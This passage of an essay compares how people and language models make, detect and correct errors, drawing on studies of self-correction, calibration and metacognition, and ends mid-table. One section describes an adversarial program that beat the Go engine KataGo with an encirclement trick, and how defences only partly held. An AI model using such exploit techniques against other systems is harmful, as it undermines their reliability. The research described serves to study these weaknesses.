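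The drop from about 97 to 86 percent is weak evidence of erratic behavior, because errors scattered at random would produce a drop of roughly this size. A solver who makes such errors and is right 97 percent of the time gets four questions in a row right only 89 percent of the time. People would show the same effect. Prolific's paid panel answered 98 percent of Rapidata's easy picture questions correctly, which works out to 92 percent for four in a row. Those questions were simpler and had only two possible answers, so the match with the best model's score is partly a coincidence, but it does show that 92 percent on such a strict measure isn't obviously unlike human performance.

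Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The five models were from the first half of 2026, so the selection was not tailored to later ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam is a good test of whether a model is dependable on simple tasks, which is its stated purpose. But because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for absurd failures, it can't measure what share of a model's errors are absurd.

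### The Go program and the ring

The critic's most impressive example probably comes from the board game Go, in which a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

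The attacker won with one trick rather than by playing well in general. It let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late, and lost all of it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Pelrine said a human player would have seen the danger easily.

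Defences have only partly helped. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won more than three-quarters of their games against each defended program, mostly with new versions of the encirclement.

This failure differs from a chess master overlooking a quicker checkmate, because KataGo overlooked an imminent capture of a large group, and capture is the most basic rule in Go. Extra training on examples doesn't seem to have taught it to recognize the danger in general, since variants of the trick kept working. A natural explanation is that KataGo had learned to judge whether groups were safe in the positions that come up when it plays itself, and that rings are rare there. Marcus's theory of function approximators would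 predict something close to this.

Even so, the human side of this comparison is missing, since nobody can search a grandmaster for weaknesses in the same way.

### A different mind or no understanding?

Defenders of machines reply that an unusual pattern of errors shows an unusual mind or unusual training, and that neither rules out understanding. People with different histories also fail in different places. The children who worked in Indian markets could calculate a customer's change but often failed written subtraction, while schoolchildren did the reverse. If either group were the baseline, the other would seem to make mistakes that "nobody who understood" would make, but it would be unfair to conclude that the other group didn't understand subtraction.

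A language model learns from stranger input than any child does. It typically receives words as chunks instead of letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word it can define and translate. A person who makes that mistake probably can't spell. The same mistake by a model may be no more evidence of poor language skills than a color-blind person's confusion of red and green is evidence that they don't know traffic law.

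The reply correctly identifies the gap in the critic's argument. The more a machine's pattern of errors differs from the human one, the less reason we have to use human failure rates to cap the likelihood ratio. Half of all machines that understand a subject might fail a question that one person in 200 fails, which would lower the cap from 200 to 2. Treating every departure from the human pattern as a defect would be a form of mechanistic chauvinism.

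Saying that a model has a "different mind" could excuse any error, even a broken calculator's, unless the explanation names the difference and predicts where errors will occur. The explanation for letter-counting errors meets this standard reasonably well. Models usually receive text as tokens that can span several letters, so a model that receives the letters one at a time should count them better.

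The reply is much weaker when the errors follow the limits of the training material rather than anything in the subject. BERT did well only when certain words gave the answer away, and KataGo judged groups of stones well only when they had familiar shapes. In both cases, the pattern of errors shows that the method doesn't capture what the task is about. This would be true even if people made exactly the same mistakes, because the evidence is what the errors have in common. It is harder to say whether KataGo understands Go in some other respect, since it plays ordinary positions better than anyone alive.

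### The cost of errors nobody expects

Strange errors make a system harder to use safely, even if they prove nothing about understanding. Suppose a clerk and a model each process 1,000 insurance claims and make 20 mistakes, and a supervisor has time to check the 200 claims that look hardest. If 16 of the clerk's mistakes are among those 200, the supervisor can catch them. But if the model's mistakes are spread evenly over all 1,000 claims, the supervisor can catch only 4.

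People also have to decide which tasks to give a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this judgment in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 judgments covering 79 kinds of task. Most randomly paired questions led to no revision. When people did generalize, they did so fairly predictably, and they seemed to infer more from a wrong answer than a right one.

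These habits can mislead people. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly work out where Claire was playing in a soccer match once the players had swapped positions, people became more confident that it could do the same for Alice in an almost identical problem, but it couldn't. In principle, a more capable model can even do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second can do more, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem will trust it with basic ones, which it can't solve.

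To see whether this happens, Vafa and colleagues estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when wrongly trusting a model was treated as being as bad as wrongly distrusting it. When misplaced trust was treated as about a hundred times worse, GPT-4 came last. This is probably because people trust a model more when it gets more answers right, and they extend some of that trust to questions it will get wrong.

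The ranking exaggerates the effect. In the high-stakes case, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. Because this case weights wrong answers so heavily, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about a model's wrong answers. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 percent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 percent. It is more worrying that people would have trusted every model's wrong answers at least this much.

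Those models are now old, and users may have learned more about where models fail. Vafa's team also didn't test how well people predict other people. People can be bad at this, as the strong chess players were when they predicted how many Masters would find the shorter checkmate. But employers have long experience of what human workers get wrong, along with references, qualifications and checks designed around those errors. With a new model, they have to build up much of that knowledge again. A second model may not be much help as a check, because in the picture tests, networks of quite different designs tended to fail on the same images, more so than two people did.

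## How well people catch and correct their own errors

A sceptic can concede that people make as many errors as machines but argue that people then notice and fix their errors. Studdiford and Lupyan made this point about the painting question. On this view, the robustness premise should be about final answers: anyone who understands a subject will find and fix their errors in it if they have the chance.

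The proposal combines three claims:

- People detect their own errors without a prompt.
- People repair an error once something has alerted them to it.
- People know in advance where they are likely to go wrong.

Someone may be good at avoiding, noticing or correcting errors without being good at the other two. A student may see that an answer is impossible but not know how to fix it, and a good speller may not know which words she gets wrong.

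### A model of checking

Suppose a solver answers some questions and then looks over the answers. Let e be the share of first answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors the solver detects, and r the share of detected errors the solver repairs. Checking can also do damage, so let f be the share of right answers that the solver spoils by changing them. Then

final error = e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)f

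Suppose people get 20% of their first answers wrong (e = 0.20), notice 60% of those errors (d = 0.6), fix 80% of the errors they notice (r = 0.8), and spoil 2% of their right answers (f = 0.02). After checking, 10.4% of all answers are errors that survived and 1.6% are right answers that were spoiled, so the error rate falls by two-fifths, to 12%. If people who understand a subject check this well, a wrong answer after checking can multiply the odds that someone doesn't understand it by at most about 8, compared with 5 for a wrong first answer.

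Checking helps only if the solver repairs more answers than they spoil. With the same d, r and f, checking breaks even at an initial error rate of 4 percent. Someone who started at 2 percent would end at 3 percent, though a solver that accurate would probably spoil fewer right answers. A high detection rate means little unless we also know f, because a solver who doubts every answer will catch every error.

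The third claim affects d even though it is not in the formula, because someone who knows where they tend to go wrong can spend their checking time there.

### Slips and mistakes of conception

People are very good at catching their errors when they already know which response they should have made. Rabbitt (1966) had people respond to a continuous series of signals by choosing among four or ten responses. When they corrected an error, the correction came 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than the same response normally did. In another experiment, people corrected their errors accurately even though Rabbitt gave them no sign that they had made any.

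People correct some errors even earlier, before they complete the wrong response. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments that recorded activity in people's arm muscles. The muscle for the wrong response often began to contract, but too weakly to produce it, and the person then responded correctly. These false starts were ten times as common as actual errors, so people stopped about ten of every eleven wrong movements.

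Psychologists call such errors slips, meaning the intention was right but the execution was wrong. In a mistake of conception, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. In the librarian problem, someone who means to multiply 7 by 9 but writes 36 has made a slip, while someone who subtracts the four torn books has made a mistake of conception.

Blavier and colleagues explain that people can detect a slip by comparing what they did with what they meant to do. After a mistake of conception, the action matches the intention, so people can detect the error only from the result, and only if they have some idea of what the result should be.

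Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, estimates in *Thinking is Bad* (2008) that people detect roughly 85 to 99 percent of slips such as typing errors, 40 to 60 percent of errors in formulas, and almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as leaving out a cost.

One of Panko's experiments with Ralph Sprague shows how an omission can escape notice. The instructions described crews of two working three eight-hour days to build a wall, which makes 48 hours of labor. Slightly more than half of the errors were omissions, and nearly all of these left out the crew size, the days or the hours. Someone who forgets the crew size gets 24 hours, which looks reasonable. Panko blames the wording of the task for the unusually high number of omissions.

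Aviation incidents show a similar pattern. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analyzed incidents that pilots and others reported to a US safety database. Few involved slips. Most involved forgotten actions or faulty intentions, and most of these required an air traffic controller to intervene. Alexander infers that pilots correct their slips before anything worth reporting happens. That is plausible, but pilots presumably also correct some of their faulty plans without reporting them, so the database overstates how much they depend on controllers.

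The proposal may seem so obvious because we remember the errors we caught but not the ones we never noticed, so we seem to catch nearly all of them. Diary studies have the same gap. For *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Abigail Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday errors in a diary study and classified how people had noticed them. Such a diary is a good source on how people detect errors, but it can't show how many they miss, because nobody writes down an error they never noticed.

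Most of the failures critics cite are more like mistakes of conception than slips. When a model recommends walking to the car wash, its answer follows from its reasoning about distance rather than from a mistyped word. People are best at correcting slips, so that skill is of little use in comparing them with models.

### Looking over finished work

People have more chances to notice an error when a problem has several steps. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had 20 people solve two statistics problems. Half thought aloud as they worked, and half were told to check each step after completing it. They detected 25 of their 56 errors, or 45 percent, and about half of the detected errors were in computation. People most often noticed an error because a calculation had produced an extreme value, so errors that led to ordinary-looking numbers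 were more likely to go unnoticed.

The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, but people tended to follow them in a routine or superficial way. This suggests that a general reminder to check helps less than one might hope.

Carl Martin Allwood examined how students catch errors in a 1984 study. Students sometimes suspected that something was wrong, sometimes had a specific error in mind, and sometimes went back over their work with no suspicion at all. Panko reports that these routine checks often found errors the other two methods had missed. Many of the errors that students never found had aroused no suspicion.

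Larger datasets give similar detection rates. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people make errors in 1 to 5 percent of simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of code or a spreadsheet formula. They are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Proofreaders catch 81 percent of simple spelling errors and 66 percent of more complex ones. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people inspecting a spreadsheet found an average of 60 percent of the errors. Panko estimates that one person inspecting program code finds 20 to 40 percent of errors, but his 2008 estimate was 40 to 60 percent, so these compilations are only approximate.

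Catching 60 percent of errors still leaves long calculations unreliable. In 14 laboratory studies, an average of 3.9 percent of spreadsheet cells contained an error. At that rate, if errors are independent, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63 percent chance of including at least one error. If the developer finds and correctly fixes 60 percent of the errors, the chance is still about a third.

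In many of these inspection experiments, researchers planted the errors, so the results measure how well people check material someone else prepared. Checking your own work may be harder, because you are likely to misread the problem the same way twice. In Studdiford and Lupyan's retest, people tended to repeat their wrong answers, which gives this explanation some support.

Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at finding errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a study in which experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

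These experiments may underestimate how often people catch their own errors, because they end when the task does. Saward's *Individual Latent Error Detection (I-LED) in UK Naval Aircraft Maintenance* studied technicians who finished a job and later, when thinking back over it, realized they had made an error. An hour-long experiment would record these errors as uncaught.

### The bat and the ball

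If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

The problem is a good test of the first two claims because the usual wrong answer is easy to check. Nearly every adult can do the arithmetic, and a person who did it would find the error in seconds.

In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem. They tried various ways of making people reflect, but people often still gave the wrong answer. Many kept it even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it, especially when the answer was approximately right. If the bat costs $1 and the ball 10 cents, the total is correct but the difference is 90 cents, which someone checking casually might accept as close enough to a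 dollar.

Practice and simple feedback don't help most people. In *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) had people solve a series of similar problems. Some learned to avoid the error, but most kept making it.

Explaining the error works much better. In a 2021 study, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that after people read why the usual answer is wrong, most solved new versions correctly, even when they had to answer quickly. So they could already do the arithmetic, but had kept misreading "costs $1 more" even after repeated mistakes.

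This is a serious problem for the second claim. People repair slips almost automatically once they notice them, because they already know the right response. When the mistake is in how they understand the problem, they may need someone to tell them what it was. Many people who can add and subtract don't recover on this problem when told only "that's wrong", so a critic who requires a model to do so is asking for more than those people can manage.

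### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

People may keep their wrong answers because they judge their own reasoning leniently. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. In their second experiment, 174 online workers gave quick answers to five short logic problems. They then wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer. Finally, they saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant.

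For one problem, the researchers presented participants' own arguments as another participant's and told them they had originally given a different answer. This substitute answer was correct if the participant's real answer had been wrong, and a common wrong answer otherwise.

About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch. The results for 86 who hadn't can be put in terms of the model:

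| | Writing an argument for their own answer | Judging that argument as someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 47% | 57% |
| Wrong answers put right (d·r) | 5% | 69% |
| Right answers spoiled (f) | 24% | 43% |
| Wrong after | 57% | 36% |

On this problem, writing an argument made people's answers worse, because they corrected very few errors and abandoned a fair number of right answers. Averaged over all five problems and all participants, writing an argument made no difference. A chance to reconsider therefore does not guarantee improvement, at least when people use it to defend what they have already said.

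People rejected their own arguments 58 percent of the time when they thought the arguments were a stranger's. They were also more discerning, rejecting 69 percent of their arguments for wrong answers and 43 percent of those for right ones.

But the second column overstates how well people can correct themselves. Those who rejected their own bad argument didn't have to work out the right answer, because the researchers had already presented it as their own answer. The experiment shows that people can often recognize a bad argument they have just made, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could replace it with a good one.

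The exclusions also affect the result. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems, so the remaining participants may have been paying less attention. Sixty-one percent of people who had the right answer before the switch noticed it, compared with 30 percent of those who had a wrong one.

### What confidence reveals

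People can sense that something is wrong without acting on it. In 2013 the psychologist Wim De Neys and colleagues gave people the bat-and-ball problem and an easy version in which the bat costs $1. Those who wrongly answered "10 cents" to the original were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the easy version. De Neys takes this as a sign that people detect a conflict between their answer and the problem even when they don't resolve it.

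The finding supports a weak form of the first claim. If people feel more doubt when they are wrong, they could use that doubt to decide what to check. But these people still gave the wrong answer, so their doubt did not lower their final error rate. The average drop in confidence could also come from a minority who felt strong doubt while the others felt none.

Knowing where one is weak depends partly on calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right 80 percent of the time when they are 80 percent sure. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give odds that their answers were right. Even at odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten. Weather forecasters are far better calibrated. When they give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. They make the same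 kind of judgment every day and soon find out whether they were right, while few people get such regular feedback on their other opinions.

People know about some of their habitual errors. Blavier and colleagues mention those who check the date in January because they know they tend to write the previous year. But this knowledge comes from having caught the same error before, so it is least likely to cover the errors people never notice. People can also know that they are fallible in general without knowing which parts of their work to check. Panko describes an unpublished study in which developers were asked whether their spreadsheets contained an error. They often replied that they didn't see how, after spending "so much time" on testing, and always added that of course everyone makes mistakes.

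### Paper, instruments and other people

Much of what looks like self-correction depends on things outside the person. Writing out a calculation lets people go back over their steps. When a key doesn't turn, they learn that they have the wrong one. When a pilot misunderstands a clearance, the controller can correct the mistake.

Colleagues help because they miss different errors, but the benefit is limited. In one of Panko's experiments, individuals found 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet, and teams of three found 83 percent. If three people's misses were unrelated, together they would have found 95 percent. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for everyone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) found a similar average of 81 percent without forming teams, by combining the corrections of every possible trio of students.

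Professional software owes much of its reliability to team inspections and repeated testing. Panko reports that companies remove roughly 90 percent of the errors in a program before releasing it. No single inspector finds nearly that many. In the early 2000s, Microsoft's development teams spent 40 to 60 percent of their working time on testing.

Whether the human baseline should include these aids depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the comparison is meant to inform deployment decisions, the baseline should include them, because people would have them on the job.

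When we judge a person's understanding, it matters which part of the correction the aid supplies. Paper mostly relieves memory, an auxiliary factor, and the person still has to detect and repair the error. A key that won't turn shows the person that there is an error but not how to repair it. A colleague who explains the right answer supplies both detection and repair, so the corrected answer is evidence mainly of the colleague's understanding. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same aids, measure d, r and f separately for each, and compare first answers with first answers. Comparing a model's first attempt with an accountant's audited books would compare one solver's e with the final error of an entire office.

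## How well language models catch and correct their own errors

Some critics hold that none of the three claims about self-correction is true of machines. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes people as monitoring their uncertainty, double-checking facts and withholding judgment, and states that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely", where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. The evidence on correction seemed to support this view in 2023, but it has changed a good deal since, more for some claims than for others.

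### Early models got worse when they checked

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, without any hint about which answers were right. On 200 school arithmetic questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one review and 89 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell much further, from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review.

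The models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. The instructions may also partly explain the losses, since asking a model to look for problems suggests that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on arithmetic with that kind of request, but only half a point when asked just to verify the answer and explain.

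Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but the experimenters had used the answer key to stop each model once it was right. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 percent. Stopping at that point prevents a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so further attempts can't lower its score.

Another problem is that reviewing an answer takes extra computation that a model could use in other ways. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another got 83.0 percent of the arithmetic problems right, using nine responses per question. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2 percent right.

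### Learning to backtrack

Reasoning models learn to check their work mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero without showing it how to check its work. The scoring program rewarded the model only for correct results and for using the required response format.

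During training, the model's responses grew longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Rewarding right answers probably also strengthened the habit of going back after a mistake, because attempts that do so reach the right answer more often. However, *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that other researchers had found some self-reflection in models before reinforcement learning began.

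Language models can re-check their answers at length without correcting them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. Over 90 percent of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the total but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

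These figures understate the value of backtracking. Many first answers were already right, and a good checker leaves those alone. The method also misses any error that a model corrected before its first answer. But when Kang and colleagues trained two other models on examples with more re-examination, accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all of it because the first answers were better. This suggests that checking does not explain all of the gain.

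### A second look at newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the basic test with five newer models. The models had no tools and no information about whether their first answers were right. This time a second look helped on average on every set of tasks, though by very different amounts. The published results give the quantities in the formula:

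| Task and model | Wrong before | Wrong answers put right (d·r) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 74% | 0% | 6% |
| Logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 14% | 24% | 68% |
| Hard reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9% | 0.5% | 18% |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 12% | 77% | 87% |
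| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 16% | 27% | 65% |

A solution to one of the logic puzzles is a set of true and false values that satisfies a long formula, which is hard to find but easy to check. Answers to the bat-and-ball problem are also easy to check, yet many people keep their wrong answer.

The expert questions come from the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77 percent of its right answers there to wrong ones. But it had answered only 11 percent of the questions correctly at first, and most of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which it could change without failing to recognize a good answer.

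Gemini 3 Pro repaired only 9 percent of its errors on the hard reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves less to fix on a second pass. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly reports that a DeepSeek model with 94 percent accuracy repaired 16.7 percent of its errors, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8 percent. The paper calls this a paradox, but it need not be one, because the few errors a good solver still makes are likely to be the hardest to fix.

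The same study found that a version of Claude detected 10.1 percent of its errors but corrected 29.1 percent. The formula assumes that a solver has to detect an error before repairing it, but a model that solves the problem again can get it right without detecting the first error. The d·r column above may therefore include repairs made without detection.

### The same error in someone else's words

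People reject more of their own bad arguments when they think the arguments are a stranger's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested language models for a similar effect by placing an error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued from there. The measure was

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

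Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent, meaning that for every 100 errors a model corrected in a user's message, it corrected roughly 36 in its own reply. The errors were identical in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

The corresponding rates in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues were 5 and 69 percent, which gives people a blind spot of 93 percent. But the comparison doesn't reliably favor either people or models, because the experiments differed in two ways. Trouche and colleagues had already supplied the right answer in the second condition, whereas the models had to find it. The people had also made the errors themselves, whereas Tsui wrote the errors into the models' replies.

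The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these when they appeared in a user's message. Most of the remaining errors may have been beyond the models' ability. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't test whether a model would also reject right ones more readily, as people did.

The causes also seem to differ between people and models. People may be less critical of arguments they have committed to, but Tsui attributes much of the models' blind spot to training on polished replies, which rarely contain words like "wait" or "hold on". Further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced a small Llama model's blind spot by 76 percent. The model improved on mathematics problems even though over 98 percent of those examples were not about mathematics.

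Adding "Wait" after the error worked even better, reducing the average blind spot by 89 percent. Qwen3-32B, for example, corrected 4.5 percent of the errors with its reasoning mode off, 79 percent when "Wait" followed them, and 89 percent with reasoning mode on. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and found a related effect. They put a wrong claim in a model's working and asked the model to audit it. In other trials, they also presented a copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own working, but did so in 26 of 30 trials when the copy appeared as a memory. The effect was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, though generally weaker in the two reasoning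 models.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, whatever its label. In a further test on one model, setting the copy apart produced part of the effect, and the label produced the rest. The researchers also counted only explicit rejections, and models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. Their result is therefore more about whether models point out an error than about whether their final answers are wrong.

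### Consistent and wrong

A reviewer who shares the author's misconception will approve the author's mistake. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined this by having ten models produce something to a specification, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether the result met it. The tests covered 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for single examples and 0.60 for lists of examples.

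On medical cases, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more physician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. The study covered only ten models, so this is suggestive at best, and a given model's agreement on a concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as an independent check. People have the same problem when they misread a question the same way twice.

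Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, shows how hard such errors can be to notice. The study tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from 59 percent. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

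Asking the models to explain their answers raised accuracy but did not reduce the passage's effect. Their final answers followed from their reasoning about as often with the passage (85 percent) as without it (86 percent), so checking the answer against the steps would miss most of the errors the passage caused. These are mistakes of conception, like that of the radiologists who looked only for lung nodules.

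The "more confident" in the title refers to how difficult the models rated the problems, not to how sure they were of their answers. The passage lowered scores by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter they had rated hardest. Part of that difference was unavoidable, because models had never solved 42 percent of the hardest-rated cases even without the passage. Models also rated problems about a fifth of a point out of ten easier when the passage was included, which could be chance.

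### Do models know where they are weak?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether a solver is more confident when right than when wrong. Self-correction depends mainly on sensitivity, because a solver needs to know which answers to doubt. Someone who is 80 percent sure of every answer and right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers to check.

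Language models' confidence scores on multiple-choice questions have sometimes been well calibrated, but models are mostly overconfident when they express confidence in words. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) reports that the confidence figures models give are mostly between 80 and 100 percent, and that models tend to favor answers they have already chosen. People are also overconfident on general-knowledge questions, but they were tested on different questions, so these results can't be used to judge whether people or models are more overconfident.

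In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested more directly whether models know their own weaknesses. They asked 20 models to predict whether they could answer particular questions, then compared the predictions with the results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. Once the researchers adjusted for overall differences in accuracy, a model that said it could answer a question was barely more likely to get it right than one that said it couldn't.

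The models had some idea of what is difficult for language models in general, but little idea of their own strengths. Moran and Whiting noticed that reasoning models were trying to solve the mathematics problems before predicting, which had made mathematics look like an exception. Attempting a problem first is a sensible way to decide whether to trust an answer, and people do it too, but it isn't the same as knowing one's weaknesses in advance. The study had no human participants.

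These results suggest that models' metacognition is weakest where it would need to be specific to the model, but they don't show that models lack it entirely.

### Help from outside

Many claims about self-correcting AI agents concern systems that run code, test it or search the web. Each kind of help has a human counterpart:

| Help for the model | What the help supplies | Similar human condition |
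|---|---|---|
| A request to review its answer | A reason to check | A student told to look over an exam |
| Room to write out its reasoning | Memory | Pencil and paper |
| A verdict of "wrong" | Detection | Simple feedback on the bat-and-ball problem |
| A failed software test or a proof checker's error message | Detection, and often a clue to the location | A key that won't turn |
| A critique from another model | Detection, and perhaps repair | A colleague's review |

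Reinforcement learning also relies on answer keys and software tests, but only during training. When the trained model later corrects itself without them, the check is internal, as it is when a former student uses a habit learned from a teacher.

Outside feedback helps models detect their errors, but they can still fail to fix them. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of earlier work, found that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complicated rules, models were given detailed feedback about the rules they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 percent. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four small open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even when told where the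 error was.

A model that is given a tool for finding its errors also has to act on the results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to test whether the web links they cited worked. In the final answers, 0.6 percent of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5 percent for GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool can't detect when a working link fails to support the claim it is cited for.

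Telling a solver only that its answer is wrong helps much less when the solver has misunderstood the task. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Only 23 percent of the questions met the rules. After being told which questions had failed, the models explained why and tried again. This raised the share of valid questions to 44 percent, so about 27 percent of the replacements were valid, hardly better than the first attempts. In 81 percent of the failures the researchers classified, the model repeated the same kind of fault. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others.

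Other language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders, so these figures are approximate. The repeated faults don't clearly distinguish the tested models from humans, since most people also kept making the same error on the bat-and-ball problem after simple feedback.

### Is self-correction the real difference?

Self-correction seems to draw on understanding but to be partly a separate skill. Repairing an error usually requires some knowledge of the subject, but the habit of looking for errors can improve without any new knowledge, as it did when Tsui added "Wait" or trained a model on corrections outside mathematics. People can also have the necessary knowledge and not use it, as the bat-and-ball experiments showed.

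An uncorrected error is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. People inspecting spreadsheets missed about 40 percent of the errors. If those people understood the spreadsheets, missing an error raises the odds that someone lacks understanding by a factor of at most 2.5. A successful correction can be better evidence that a model understands, if the prompt contained no hints and the model didn't just get lucky on a second attempt.

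The simple version of the proposal, that people correct their errors and language models can't, was reasonable in 2023 but is now false. Whether a narrower version survives depends on the kind of error:

- When an answer is easy to check, recent models can correct many of their errors without help. People remain excellent at correcting slips in their own actions, but no comparable test puts current models behind them.
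- When the solver has misunderstood the problem, both people and models often fail to notice. The available studies give no good reason to think that people do much better.
- When the task is to predict one's own weaknesses, people may have a real advantage because they can remember past errors. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no such record unless its developers supply one. But people's memories cover only the errors they eventually noticed.

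These studies either predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 or tested much weaker models, so any remaining gap may be smaller than they suggest.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would give people and models the same new problems, with opportunities for slips, omissions and misunderstandings. The problems would have to be hard for both, because a solver who is right 97 percent of the time makes only three errors in every hundred problems. The researchers would first use explanations and what-if questions to select participants who understand the subject. Everyone would then return to their answers under several conditions, with different problems in each:

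| Second attempt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The problem again, without the first answer | What a fresh attempt achieves |
| The first answer, with a neutral request to check it | Detection and repair without outside information |
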